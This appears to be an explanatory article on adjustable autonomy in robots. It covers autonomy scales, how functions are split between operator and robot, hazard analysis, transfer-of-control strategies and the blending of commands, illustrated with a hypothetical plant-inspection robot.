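# Adjustable autonomy in robots: keeping a person in control and what that saves in verification

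## What adjustable autonomy is and how it is meant to make robots safer

Adjustable autonomy is a way of designing a robot so that the amount it does by itself can change while it is working. A person may steer every movement from a distance, then a few minutes later let the robot find its own way while they watch or do something else. Engineers also call this variable or sliding autonomy. The idea developed in undersea and space robotics, where continuous remote control was awkward and complete independence was not achievable, and researchers have since applied it in refineries, hospitals and kitchens. Its appeal is partly convenience and partly safety. If a person can always take back control, the robot's designers seem to have less to prove about the decisions it makes alone.

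### One robot at four levels

A hypothetical robot inspects a chemical plant, where it shares the walkways with workers. It weighs 80 kilograms and drives at up to one metre per second. It carries cameras, a laser scanner, a gas detector and a small arm that can turn a hand valve. The operator, meaning whoever controls or supervises the robot, sits in a control room and communicates with it by radio. With a household robot, the operator might be an untrained owner. The robot's current job is to drive to a pump and read the pump's pressure gauge.

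Under direct control, or teleoperation, the operator watches the camera picture and commands each movement with a joystick.

Under shared control, the operator steers while the robot's software adds its own commands, and the robot's motion combines both sets of commands. For example, if the operator pushes the stick forward and the laser scanner detects a ladder leaning across the walkway, the software slows the wheels and steers the robot around it.

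Supervised autonomy changes the operator's job more than the robot's route. The operator tells the robot which pump to inspect, and the robot plans the route, drives there and reads the gauge. The operator watches and can stop the robot or go back to driving it by joystick.

When the robot acts alone, it makes its round at night and stores the readings. Somebody may look at the log in the morning, but nobody watches it drive.

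An adjustable design offers several of these levels and allows switching between them during a single round. The robot might cross a fenced tank yard alone, pass a maintenance crew under supervision, and go past scaffolding missing from its map under joystick control. Any change in who controls a function is called a transfer of control, and a transfer from robot to person is called a takeover.

### Autonomy, hazards and proof

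The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who have to show that autonomous systems are safe, defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. A kettle that switches itself off at the boil also works without a person, but under the glossary's terms it would be automatic. The glossary reserves "autonomous" for decisions that a person might otherwise have taken and that require some understanding of the situation, such as whether the object ahead is a person or a lamp-post. It associates such decisions with open environments, a very large range of options and uncertainty about how to interpret events. The inspection robot on a shared walkway faces all three, and each makes it harder to test every case in advance.

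In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a technical report from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Beer, Fisk and Rogers define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan based on what it senses, and act towards a goal with little or no outside control. This definition suits adjustable autonomy better, because an extent can go up and down.

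The remaining terms come from safety engineering. A hazard is a condition that can develop into an accident through ordinary events. For example, a robot approaching a blind corner at full speed is a hazard even if the far side is empty. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the robot must or must not do to control a hazard, for instance that it must stay below 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person (again illustrative). Verification means showing that the robot meets such requirements, by analysis, mathematical proof or testing. Whether 0.3 metres per second is slow enough is a question for what the York glossary calls validation, the evaluation of whether the specification itself is correct. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The York glossary lists the broader term, assurance case.

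### Scales of autonomy

The earliest scale came from work on remotely operated submersibles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten steps, which later authors reworded and renumbered. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. Over the next few steps, it lists the options, narrows them down, and then suggests one. At the step after that, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and one step higher, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At the highest steps, it acts on its own, and the steps differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

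The same level number can mean different things in different sources. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses a version of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, in which level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto an action. Beer and colleagues' table lists the bottom step twice, which moves the later steps up by one, so level 6 means that the robot acts only after approval. If two suppliers promised "level 6" for the inspection robot's valve arm but used different tables, then with the operator out of the room one robot would wait for approval, while the other would turn the valve once the time for a veto ran out.

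*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents a ten-point autonomy scale specifically for robots. It divides a task into sensing, planning and acting, and states for each level whether the person, the robot or both do each part.

| Level | What the person and the robot do |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person does the whole task. |
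| Teleoperation | The person plans and steers; the robot helps to carry out the action. |
| Assisted teleoperation | The person steers; the robot steps in, for example to avoid an obstacle. |
| Batch processing | The person sets the goal and the plan; the robot carries them out. |
| Decision support | Both work out plans; the person picks one and the robot carries it out. |
| Shared control with human initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts; the person follows its progress and may step in with new goals. |
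| Shared control with robot initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts, and prompts the person when it has difficulty. |
| Executive control | The person gives an abstract goal; the robot does the rest. |
| Supervisory control | The robot does the whole task; the person watches continuously and can override it. |
| Full autonomy | The robot does the whole task without a person. |

Beer and colleagues use "shared control" for arrangements in which the robot drives and a person may step in, which is closer to supervised autonomy in the inspection example. They use "assisted teleoperation" when the person's and the robot's commands are mixed. Their levels are ordered more by who plans than by how closely a person watches. Supervisory control therefore ranks above executive control, even though the supervisor watches all the time and a person who only gave a goal may have left the room. This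 makes the ranking awkward for anyone relying on a person to catch mistakes.

### What a single number hides

Two robots could easily get the same overall autonomy score yet pose quite different hazards. Suppose the inspection robot maps the plant, tracks the workers and detects gas leaks without help, but moves only when the operator pushes the joystick. Its sensing is highly autonomous, while a person makes every decision. Another robot might drive a memorised route by itself and detect very little on the way.

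The 1978 scale cannot distinguish between these two robots because it deals mainly with choosing and carrying out actions and leaves out how the machine gathers and processes information, as Beer and colleagues point out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by rating a system separately on acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The joystick-driven robot scores high on the first two and low on the others.

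A change of level may also affect just one function. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes kitchen robots that people command with an eye tracker and a cap that picks up brain signals. The user chooses objects and gives commands in much the same way at the lowest and middle settings. Only navigation differs. At the middle setting, the user picks a landmark and the robot drives there.

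Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) take the objection further in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. They reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used "autonomous" without stating or implying a definition. The definitions they did find were usually based on how little a person intervened. Kim and colleagues object that such a measure assumes human and robot involvement add up to a fixed total, so that if the human's share is 90 per cent, the robot's must be 10. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones can both keep a human operator very busy, but the teleoperated robot does nothing without its operator, while the drones do a great deal by themselves. Human involvement and robot involvement therefore need separate measures.

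None of these measures records who is accountable for the outcome. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in medical care, proposes that reports on clinical systems also state who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. A single level of autonomy is a handy summary in conversation, but it is too coarse a specification for a robot that can hurt someone, so the designer has to specify the level for each function.

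### From undersea arms to Mars crews

When Sheridan and Verplank wrote, divers were nearing the limits of depth and skill, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed unaided. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer at the remote site handles short stretches of work under restricted conditions while a person watches, reprograms it and occasionally takes the controls. An experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already had most of these features. Its operator could teach it to unscrew a nut, start the routine with a button, and take over at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing stop.

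The same arrangement was spreading through industry, and it changed the work of the people in charge. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

The phrase "adjustable autonomy" came into wider use in the 1990s. From 1994 on, engineers building control software for space robots at NASA's Johnson Space Center repeatedly found that they needed adjustable autonomy, and they began a research programme on it late in 1995. At a symposium on the subject at Stanford University in March 1999, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1999) presented *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, which considered rovers and life-support systems on a crewed mission. Astronauts and ground staff would want to control these machines in more or less detail depending on the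 situation, and the machines would have to work safely near people. Musliner and Krebsbach (1999), in *Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries*, presented a system that Honeywell was developing to help oil-refinery operators handle abnormal situations.

In the same period, Terrence Fong and Charles Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University and Charles Baur of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne developed collaborative control. A robot vehicle that is unsure how to proceed sends the person a question, as if consulting an expert, and continues with its own plan if it gets no answer.

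Autonomous control was accepted more slowly than it was developed. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, reported that spaceflight programmes mostly regarded control with reduced human supervision as an unacceptable risk and did not use it in flight. One response was to increase automation gradually. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues (2008), in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, described technology for doing this, on the condition that it must not compromise human safety. When Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, most autonomous systems in use were still near the lower end of autonomy scales, and human operators kept much of the control and legal responsibility.

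### Adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative

Fong's questioning robot is an early example of mixed initiative, in which the person and the robot each contribute what they do best when it is useful, and either may start a change. Adjustable autonomy requires only that the level of autonomy can change during operation. If the inspection robot changes level only when the operator turns a switch, it has adjustable autonomy without mixed initiative. It has both if it can also hand the steering to the operator unprompted, for example when steam covers its camera. Some contributors to the 1999 symposium, however, counted a machine's adjustments of its own autonomy as part of adjustable autonomy. Whether the robot may start a change matters for safety because that is one more decision somebody has to verify.

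### The safety argument

Suppose the inspection robot mistakes a crouching worker for a pipe fitting and drives on. If nobody can intervene, the worker's safety depends on the robot's judgement, and its designers must show that it judges correctly in more scenes than they could list or test. If an operator is watching and can stop the robot in time, the mistake causes only a few seconds' delay. A wrong decision then causes harm only when the operator also fails to stop it, so the designers can accept weaker evidence about the robot's decisions. They can put the effort into checks that are easier to make, namely whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent, whether the design satisfies them, and whether the stop button, the radio link and the takeover work every time. How much evidence this saves depends on how often the operator would miss the mistake.

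## Deciding which functions the person keeps

An operator can only catch a mistake that the design lets them see and undo. The designer has to decide what the operator does, what the robot does and what they do together before anyone can estimate how often the operator will miss a mistake. Engineers call this division of work the allocation of functions, and in a robot with adjustable autonomy it changes with the situation.

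We can apply the methods to the inspection robot, again using illustrative figures. A larger battery and a sealed casing for plant work raise its weight from 80 kilograms to 100. One remote operator watches it by video. Its kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed) is 50 joules at its top speed of one metre per second and 4.5 joules at 0.3 metres per second.

### From a list of functions to a record of reasons

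The designer first lists the robot's functions and finds the hazards of each, then chooses a level of autonomy for each function in each situation and records the reasons. The list must divide functions more finely than engineers usually do in conversation. "Navigation", for example, includes following a mapped route, noticing people, choosing a way round an obstacle and stopping. A remote operator may be good at one of these and useless at another.

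*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar sequence for building a safety case. The designer first defines what the system does autonomously, what it shares with people, and who is responsible for which part. In one example, a robot delivers small packages around an office but cannot load them, so the definition makes a human operator responsible for loading them safely. The designer then describes the places and conditions in which the robot will work. This description needs to be detailed enough to distinguish translucent doors, which a laser scanner may fail to detect, from other doors, and children from adults. For the inspection robot, the description of "workers" would have to include people who are crouching or half hidden behind a pump.

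To find the hazards, the designer goes through each operating scenario and stops at each point where the robot has to make a decision. Hawkins and colleagues list the robot's options there and combine them with the actual state of the surroundings and the state the software has registered. Their example is a mobile robot with an object on its planned path. If the software has registered the object, continuing at full speed causes a collision and continuing slowly causes a milder one. Steering round the object is safe, but stopping may leave the robot blocking the way. If the software has missed the object, the robot has no reason to steer round it, and continuing causes a collision.

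The designer of an adjustable robot should also ask whether the operator would notice the error, and which display would reveal it. An operator watching plain video might spot the crouching worker whom the software misclassified as a pipe fitting, but one watching a map of the objects the software has detected would see an empty walkway, because the map contains the same mistake. Any level of autonomy that relies on the operator's judgement therefore needs a view of the scene that does not depend on the software that may be wrong.

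The designer writes down the reasons so that someone else can check the work. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a suitably qualified person, independent of the original analysis, review both the hazardous scenarios and the rationale behind them. A list of levels alone would give that reviewer little basis for judging the allocation. If later design work reveals hazards that nobody saw at the start, the designer has to repeat the whole sequence and reconsider the allocation.

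### Four stages within a function

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes rating automation separately at four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far.

With the hand valve, the robot acquires information by pointing its camera at the valve and sampling the air. Analysing that information means working out that the joint upstream is probably leaking. Someone then has to decide whether to close the valve, and either a person or the robot has to turn it. A designer might automate the first two stages heavily, leave the decision to the operator, and let the arm turn the valve once the operator approves. Another designer might want the operator to guide the arm as well. Both robots have "a person in the loop", but if the gripper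 slips, the software has to deal with it in the first design and the operator does in the second.

The model also includes criteria for judging a proposed allocation. The primary ones concern the person: mental workload, situation awareness (how well the person grasps what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action are, and how easily the parts fit together. The effects on the person come first because automation changes the work it leaves to people. If the inspection robot's software reduced all its gas readings to "leak likely at pump 4", the operator would have less to do, but after some months might no longer be able to tell from the raw readings when the software was wrong.

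*Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) describes a design that uses this approach, dividing the functions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which are similar to the four stages. The designers estimated what the user and the robot could each do in a given situation, considered possible failures and emergencies, and left out both the fully manual and the fully autonomous modes. The operator keeps some roles, including communication, in both remaining modes. Designers of adjustable robots easily overlook the option of leaving out the extremes. On the inspection robot, leaving out the fully manual mode could mean that collision avoidance stays on even when the operator is driving by joystick.

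### What the person and the robot need from each other

A grid of stages and levels shows who does what, but not what information the person and the robot must exchange for the division to work. If the operator decides whether to close the valve and the robot closes it, the operator needs the robot's pictures, and the robot needs the operator's decision before the leak gets worse.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that close collaboration involves more than dividing up and assigning tasks. Adjustable autonomy adds another difficulty, because the designer must work out what to adjust and when, and can hardly predict how changing one function will affect the rest of the system. Coactive design therefore focuses on how the person and robot depend on each other.

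Some dependencies are hard, meaning that one party lacks something the activity requires. If the inspection robot's arm cannot lift a gate latch, someone must open the gate. Other dependencies are soft, meaning that the robot could manage alone but help would make it faster or more reliable. Both kinds of support create new needs. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog supplies navigation for a blind person, who then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

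To meet these needs, the designer works on observability, predictability and directability. The operator should be able to see the robot's status and what it has detected, predict its next move well enough to rely on it, and redirect it. These properties apply to the operator too, so the robot's software may need some sign that the operator is paying attention. Johnson and colleagues want only as much of each property as the joint work requires, because an operator can have too much information.

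Their main tool is a table in which the designer breaks the task into small steps and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each step requires. For each requirement, the designer colours one cell for the performer and one for each possible helper. The performer's cell is green if the performer can do the step alone, yellow if the performer is not perfectly reliable, orange if the performer can contribute but not enough, and red if the performer can't do it. A helper's cell is green if help would improve efficiency, yellow if it would improve reliability, orange if the performer can't do without it, and red if no help is possible. The designer then swaps the roles and fills in the table again.

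For "recognise a person on the walkway", the inspection robot would get yellow as performer and the operator yellow as helper. This scheme treats the dependency as soft, since the robot can drive without anyone watching. But if the designers accept weaker evidence about the robot's recognition in the safety case because an operator will catch its errors, the operator's help is then required, and the robot must not use that walkway unless someone is watching. If the allocation still marks the dependency as soft, a busy operator may leave the robot unwatched.

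Johnson and colleagues draw their evidence from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries competed on disaster-response tasks. It shows more about how well people and robots do a job than about how often someone gets hurt. For safety work, a more cautious approach is to draft the allocation using the four stages, check what the person and the robot need from each other in each shared function, and give the hazard analysis priority over both.

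### Hazards in a robot that helps people dress

Sharing a function can be hazardous. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* identifies the handover of control, and the situational awareness it requires of the person, as a particular concern. It also advises designers to identify the training that operators and bystanders need.

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, tried two established hazard analysis methods on Baxter, a two-armed robot that helps people into jackets, shoes or surgical gowns. Industrial safety practice mostly treats contact with a person as something to prevent, but this robot is in constant contact with the person it dresses. One researcher carried out the analysis, and another then judged how well the methods had worked.

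They used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) to analyze the robot's errors. They drew the robot's sequence of actions as a flow chart in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software, and applied five guide words to each point on the chart: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the step where the robot picks up the garment, omission means that the robot fails to pick it up, which annoys the user. Commission means that the robot picks it up without a request, which has the highest hazard rating because the user does not expect the arm to move.

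SHARD covered the software well but the user only superficially. The researchers therefore analysed the user's errors with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also looks for accidents that arise when every component works as intended but the components interact unsafely. They divided the dressing task into segments and listed what a user might do in each, such as losing their balance, stepping into the arm's path or offering the wrong arm.

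The two analyses produced 105 hazard entries for robot errors and 41 for user errors. The higher total does not mean that robot errors are more dangerous, because SHARD generates five entries at every point on the chart, and some are labelled "no hazard" or "not applicable". Of the 41 user entries, eight have the highest rating and seven are rated "no hazard".

Two of the register's user entries matter especially for adjustable autonomy because they concern a user who tries to override the robot, believing this will help. The robot may lose track of both the person and the garment, and its steps may fall out of order. The register rates this as a medium hazard. Human intervention, which is supposed to make an adjustable robot safe, can therefore be a hazard if the robot is not ready for it.

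Delgado Bellamy and colleagues describe what the methods could miss. The timing of joint actions was hard to cover fully. The analysis considered how a relative or a pet might distract or injure the user, but not how the robot might injure the relative or the pet. Slow effects were also hard to cover. Repeated small annoyances can wear away a user's trust, and help that comes too often could make a person dependent on it. The researchers suggest adding a guide word such as "periodically" and having healthcare experts assess the results. But more guide words and more people mean more combinations, and engineers already have to tailor these methods by hand, so a complete analysis may not be possible.

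They propose that, at the riskiest moments, the user confirm that the robot has perceived the scene correctly and supervise what it does next. In a survey of older adults that they cite, most participants wanted to be able to check the robot's plan on a screen before it acted. Of the four stages, the user would check the robot's analysis ("this is your left arm") and its decision ("the sleeve goes on next"), while the robot would still do the physical work. Confirming beforehand has an advantage over an emergency stop, which can itself injure a person who is halfway into a jacket.

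The researchers did not test the proposal, and their own register lists a confused user giving the robot the wrong feedback as another medium hazard. The suggested remedy is to compare the user's answer with the robot's other inputs. Asking the user to confirm is most useful when the user can easily tell the right answer and the robot cannot, such as which arm is sore today. If the user says yes to every prompt, asking adds a step without improving safety.

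### When the operator is also the person at risk

In the plant, an operator's lapse endangers somebody else, but at home the person who commands and watches the robot may also be the one who gets hurt. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) discusses this using an imagined care robot that helps older adults with their medication. Spoken reminders at set times are enough for some users, but the robot may have to do more for a user with dementia, including moving through the house. She may miss her medicine if the robot has too little autonomy, or lose her sense of independence if it has too much, and collision sensors can't detect either harm.

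The user's consent should come first as long as she understands what a change of level would mean. The change may affect her privacy, because a robot that adjusts itself to its user's condition has to sense that condition, and Reinmund and colleagues warn that audio and video from a home can capture personal information. They also list people around such a user, including relatives, friends, care workers and physicians, who may each experience the robot differently. A worried daughter may want the robot to do more, while a care worker may want it to do less because it gets in the way. Their views should be recorded, but being affected by the robot does not entitle them to decide. The user could agree early who may later raise the level and what signs would justify it. If she can no longer decide, the choice passes to whoever has authority over her care under local law.

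Who can change the robot's autonomy level is a separate question from consent. If only the user can change it, the people who most need extra help may be the least likely to ask for it. If the robot can change it by itself, a user may find the robot in her bedroom one morning without knowing why. A more cautious design would let the robot propose a higher level but require a named carer to approve it, and the user could refuse a dose or send the robot away at any time. If she refused a dose, the robot would stop insisting but tell the carer, since refusing can also be dangerous.

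As the user's memory fails, the robot takes on more of the work and she becomes less able to notice its mistakes. The safety argument for adjustable autonomy therefore weakens as the robot's autonomy grows. Someone else, perhaps a visiting nurse, has to take over the checking, or the designers need much stronger evidence about the robot's own decisions. A condition that worsens over months at least leaves time for planned reviews. Reinmund and colleagues point out that autonomy levels set in advance suit safety-critical uses but are somewhat rigid, which is probably acceptable for a medication schedule.

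Research gives little guidance on the details. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy and found that most studies took place in simulations or contrived settings, often with university students or members of the research team as operators. Their responses are a poor guide to how a person with dementia responds when a robot starts doing more.

### An allocation for the inspection robot

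The plant's hazards suggest some rough rules. The robot has to handle any hazard that develops faster than a remote operator can react. If the likely cause of a hazard is a recognition error and the operator has an independent view, the operator can supervise. A rare action that is hard to reverse can wait for a person's decision, and a function can run unattended if somebody can check its errors later.

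| Function | Main hazard | Level chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the mapped route | The robot drives at a worker whom its software has not recognised | Supervised autonomy on shared walkways; alone in the fenced tank yard | The operator may see on video what the software misses; nobody is in the yard while the gate is locked |
| Stopping for anything close ahead | The robot hits someone before the operator reacts | Alone, whatever the level of the other functions | The video arrives late and shows a narrow view, so the operator is a poor last defence |
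| Passing an obstacle missing from the map | The robot catches a scaffold pole or drops a wheel off a kerb | Shared control | The operator judges whether the gap is passable; the software limits speed and clearance |
| Reading the pressure gauges | A wrong reading leaves a failing pump in service | Alone, with every picture stored | The error moves nothing at once, and staff can check the picture |
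| Turning a hand valve | The wrong valve turns and releases or cuts off a flow | Direct control, after the operator has read the valve's tag | The action is rare and may be irreversible, so speed gains little |

A protective stop halts the robot automatically, using a simple safety function that is independent of the robot's main software. This function reacts to anything within a set distance without identifying it, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the software that tells workers from pipe fittings. The operator then only has to stop the robot for mistakes that take several seconds to develop, such as a route that leads under a crane's load. Stopping can itself be hazardous, as Hawkins and colleagues noted for their mobile robot, because a 100-kilogram machine in a narrow walkway can block an escape route. The record should therefore also state who moves the robot afterwards,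 and at which level.

Coactive design adds the conditions under which the route-following entry holds. The operator must be at the desk, with plain video beside the robot's own map, a display of where the robot will go over the next few seconds, and a stop control within reach. If the picture freezes or the operator leaves to deal with an alarm, the robot is no longer supervised, even though nothing about the robot or the walkway has changed. Similarly, the conditions for the tank yard no longer hold if somebody unlocks the gate. Each level in the table is safe only while its conditions last, so the robot must be able to detect when they end and change level without creating a new hazard.

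## Designing the transfer of control

When the operator of the inspection robot leaves the desk, or somebody unlocks the tank yard, the robot's level of autonomy has to change. The designer decides who may start the change and what the robot does during it. As Reinmund and colleagues recount, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished shared control from traded control, in which either the person or the computer is active at any one time. Traded control therefore needs a rule for who may switch. If control is shared, the designer has to specify how the robot combines the person's commands with the computer's.

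### Switching by the operator

In the simplest design, only the operator can change the robot's level of autonomy. The operator sees a reason to switch and presses a button, the software checks that the robot can work at the new level, and the display shows the change. This gives the operator less to keep track of and engineers fewer transitions to verify.

People can use the freedom to switch control modes well, at least in short trials. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) had 12 volunteers remotely drive a robot around part of a university building, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. With only a joystick, the volunteers took 366 seconds on average. When they could also switch to autonomous navigation, they took 328 seconds and rated the work as less demanding. Collisions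 were rare and did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the experiment is evidence that letting operators switch saves time and effort, but it provides little evidence about safety.

The weakness of leaving the switch to the operator is that the operator must notice when a change is needed, and an operator who has fainted cannot switch at all. Chiou and colleagues found that operators also switch for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance. Some keep returning to the level of autonomy they like.

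### Requests from the robot

A robot can ask for help when it meets something it cannot handle. It slows or stops, sends the operator a question and waits. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a control system for teams of different robots. When a robot in the team needs a position for a measurement, it suspends its mission-level autonomy until the operator supplies one. The operator can do other things in the meantime.

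However, a robot can request help only with difficulties it detects. If its software has confidently classified a crouching worker as a pipe fitting, it will not request help. Requests therefore cannot replace supervision where the main hazard is a recognition error. The designer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in office software. In the researchers' Electric Elves project, members of a research group at the University of Southern California had software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. Each assistant learned from its user's earlier answers which decisions to make itself and which to pass on. In the first version, an assistant that passed on a decision waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues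 sat in the meeting room. The researchers then changed the assistant to make the decision itself if the user did not answer within five minutes.

The time limit helped, but the assistants still made some dramatic mistakes. One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. An assistant correctly applying a learned rule postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's own assistant volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give.

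The assistants could only hand over a decision once and take it back after a fixed time. They did not consider how much harm a wrong decision could do or look for an easy way to gain more time. Scerri and colleagues replaced this approach with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. In their notation, H(5)A means that the assistant asks the human, waits five minutes and then decides for itself. D stands for a step that relaxes the timetable, such as postponing the meeting. HDHA would mean asking, postponing, asking again and finally deciding.

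They compare strategies by expected utility, the average value of the outcome with each possibility weighted by its probability. For a strategy of asking first and deciding alone at time T, it is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · [Q_person(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_agent(T) − W(T)] · ∫_T^∞ p(t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of the person answering at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision, including the damage if it is wrong, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The first integral covers answers that arrive by T, and the rest covers the case in which nobody has answered by then and the agent decides.

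An agent should ask when the person's better judgement outweighs the expected delay and the interruption. It should take the decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds how much better the person's decision would be than its own. If each minute of waiting does no more harm than the last, and the chance of an answer stays constant, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. Extending the time for an answer helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because someone who answers promptly does not need the extra time and someone who is unlikely to answer will not use it.

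No fixed time limit suits both a small meeting with the user in the office and a large meeting in which the user has only a passive part and is away from the department. For the small meeting, the model gave a utility of 14.8 for deciding at once, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting forever. For the large one, asking first scored 14.6, the same as deciding at once, and postponing as well would have lowered the score to 7.7.

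The revised assistants ran day and night for ten users from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. They repeated none of the four mistakes, although they sometimes asked a few minutes too early. Users could also set hard limits, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the software then chose only among strategies that met them.

Two features of the method need care when it is used in a robot. The meeting software treats any answer from the user as correct, but a robot's operator may be wrong when the video picture is poor. The method also puts every outcome on one scale, so enough saved time could in principle outweigh an injury. The designer can avoid this by setting the safety requirements as hard limits and comparing only the strategies that meet them.

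Suppose the inspection robot detects scaffolding that is missing from its map. It slows down to allow more time for a reply and asks the operator whether the gap is passable. If it has no answer by the time it reaches the scaffolding, it stops, and after two minutes (an illustrative figure) it calls a second person. Its strategy leaves out the final A because driving through the gap without an answer would mean giving itself more autonomy. If it has stopped in an escape route, the harm from waiting grows quickly, so it should call the second person at once.

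### Mixed initiative

To let the robot change level as well as the operator, Chiou and colleagues built a controller that switches between joystick driving and autonomous navigation when the robot makes poor progress. A separate route planner receives the building's map, without any unexpected obstacles, and calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The controller subtracts the robot's actual speed from this ideal speed to get an error e, and smooths the error over time:

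E_t = 0.06 · e_t + 0.94 · E_(t−1)

Each new reading has a weight of 6 per cent in the smoothed error E, so a brief slowdown raises E only slightly, but a long one raises it much more. In the first version, the controller switched whenever E passed 0.07 metres per second. The unsmoothed error cannot exceed 0.1, so if a robot that was making good progress gets stuck, E passes the threshold at the twentieth reading. The researchers replayed recordings of earlier drivers and chose the weight and threshold that best reproduced the drivers' own switches.

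In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. Its replacement grades the error as small, medium or large, with overlapping boundaries, and switches only when the error is large and the robot is not reversing. A reversing robot is probably getting out of a tight spot, and a switch could interrupt the manoeuvre.

In the first full experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, artificial noise disturbed the robot's laser scanner. In another, the drivers had to compare pictures of rotated three-dimensional objects while the robot still needed attention. The round trip took 419 seconds on average when only the driver could switch, 392 when only the controller could, and 374 when both could. The drivers also found the work easier when the controller could switch.

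Practice may account for some of these gains, because the results for driver-only switching came from the same people in the same maze seven months earlier. The gains are also less certain because the controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in an average run when both it and the driver could switch.

The result was less favourable in the real building. The 12 volunteers took 350 seconds with mixed initiative, which was not significantly different from the 328 seconds they took when they switched modes themselves or the 366 with the joystick alone. The number of switches per run rose from about 9 to 15. A volunteer might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it while the route planner still had the centre of the room as its goal. The error would then grow, the controller would switch to autonomous navigation, and the volunteer would switch back.

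Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control. It occurred even though the controller had to wait a couple of seconds after each change before switching again. Runs in which the controller switched more often took longer, though this may be because it intervened more for weaker drivers. The researchers suggest giving the controller more information about what the operator is trying to do, or letting the operator refuse a change in the middle of a manoeuvre.

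The main argument for mixed initiative is that the robot has a backup when the operator cannot act. One participant in the maze experiment said that the robot would do something meaningful even if completely neglected. That may be a strength in a rescue robot, but if a robot's safety case relies on somebody watching, the backup may undermine it by encouraging the operator to look away.

### Blending two commands

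With shared control, nobody has to switch. The software usually takes a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's:

u = (1 − a) · u_person + a · u_robot

The command u could be a speed or a steering angle. When a is 0, the person has full control, and when a is 1, the robot does. A designer can fix a in advance or let the software change it. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) compares a constant half-and-half mixture with a rule that gives more help as the software becomes more confident about what the person wants. It then proposes a method that also takes capability into account. Confidence about the goal is a poor guide by itself, because a robot may correctly infer which object a person wants and still be bad at picking it up.

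Blending can correct small errors smoothly and without interrupting the person. Its danger is that the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. Suppose a scaffold pole stands two metres straight ahead of the inspection robot. The centre of the robot must pass at least 0.4 metres from the centre of the pole to avoid hitting it. The operator steers 20 degrees to the left and the software steers 20 degrees to the right. Either course would pass the pole at 2 × sin 20°, or about 0.68 metres. With a = 0.5, the blended angle is

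u = 0.5 × 20° + 0.5 × (−20°) = 0°

and the robot drives straight into the pole. Giving the operator more weight does not necessarily help. With a = 0.3, the robot steers 8 degrees to the left and passes at 0.28 metres, which is still a collision. On these illustrative figures, every value of a between about 0.21 and 0.79 makes the robot hit the pole.

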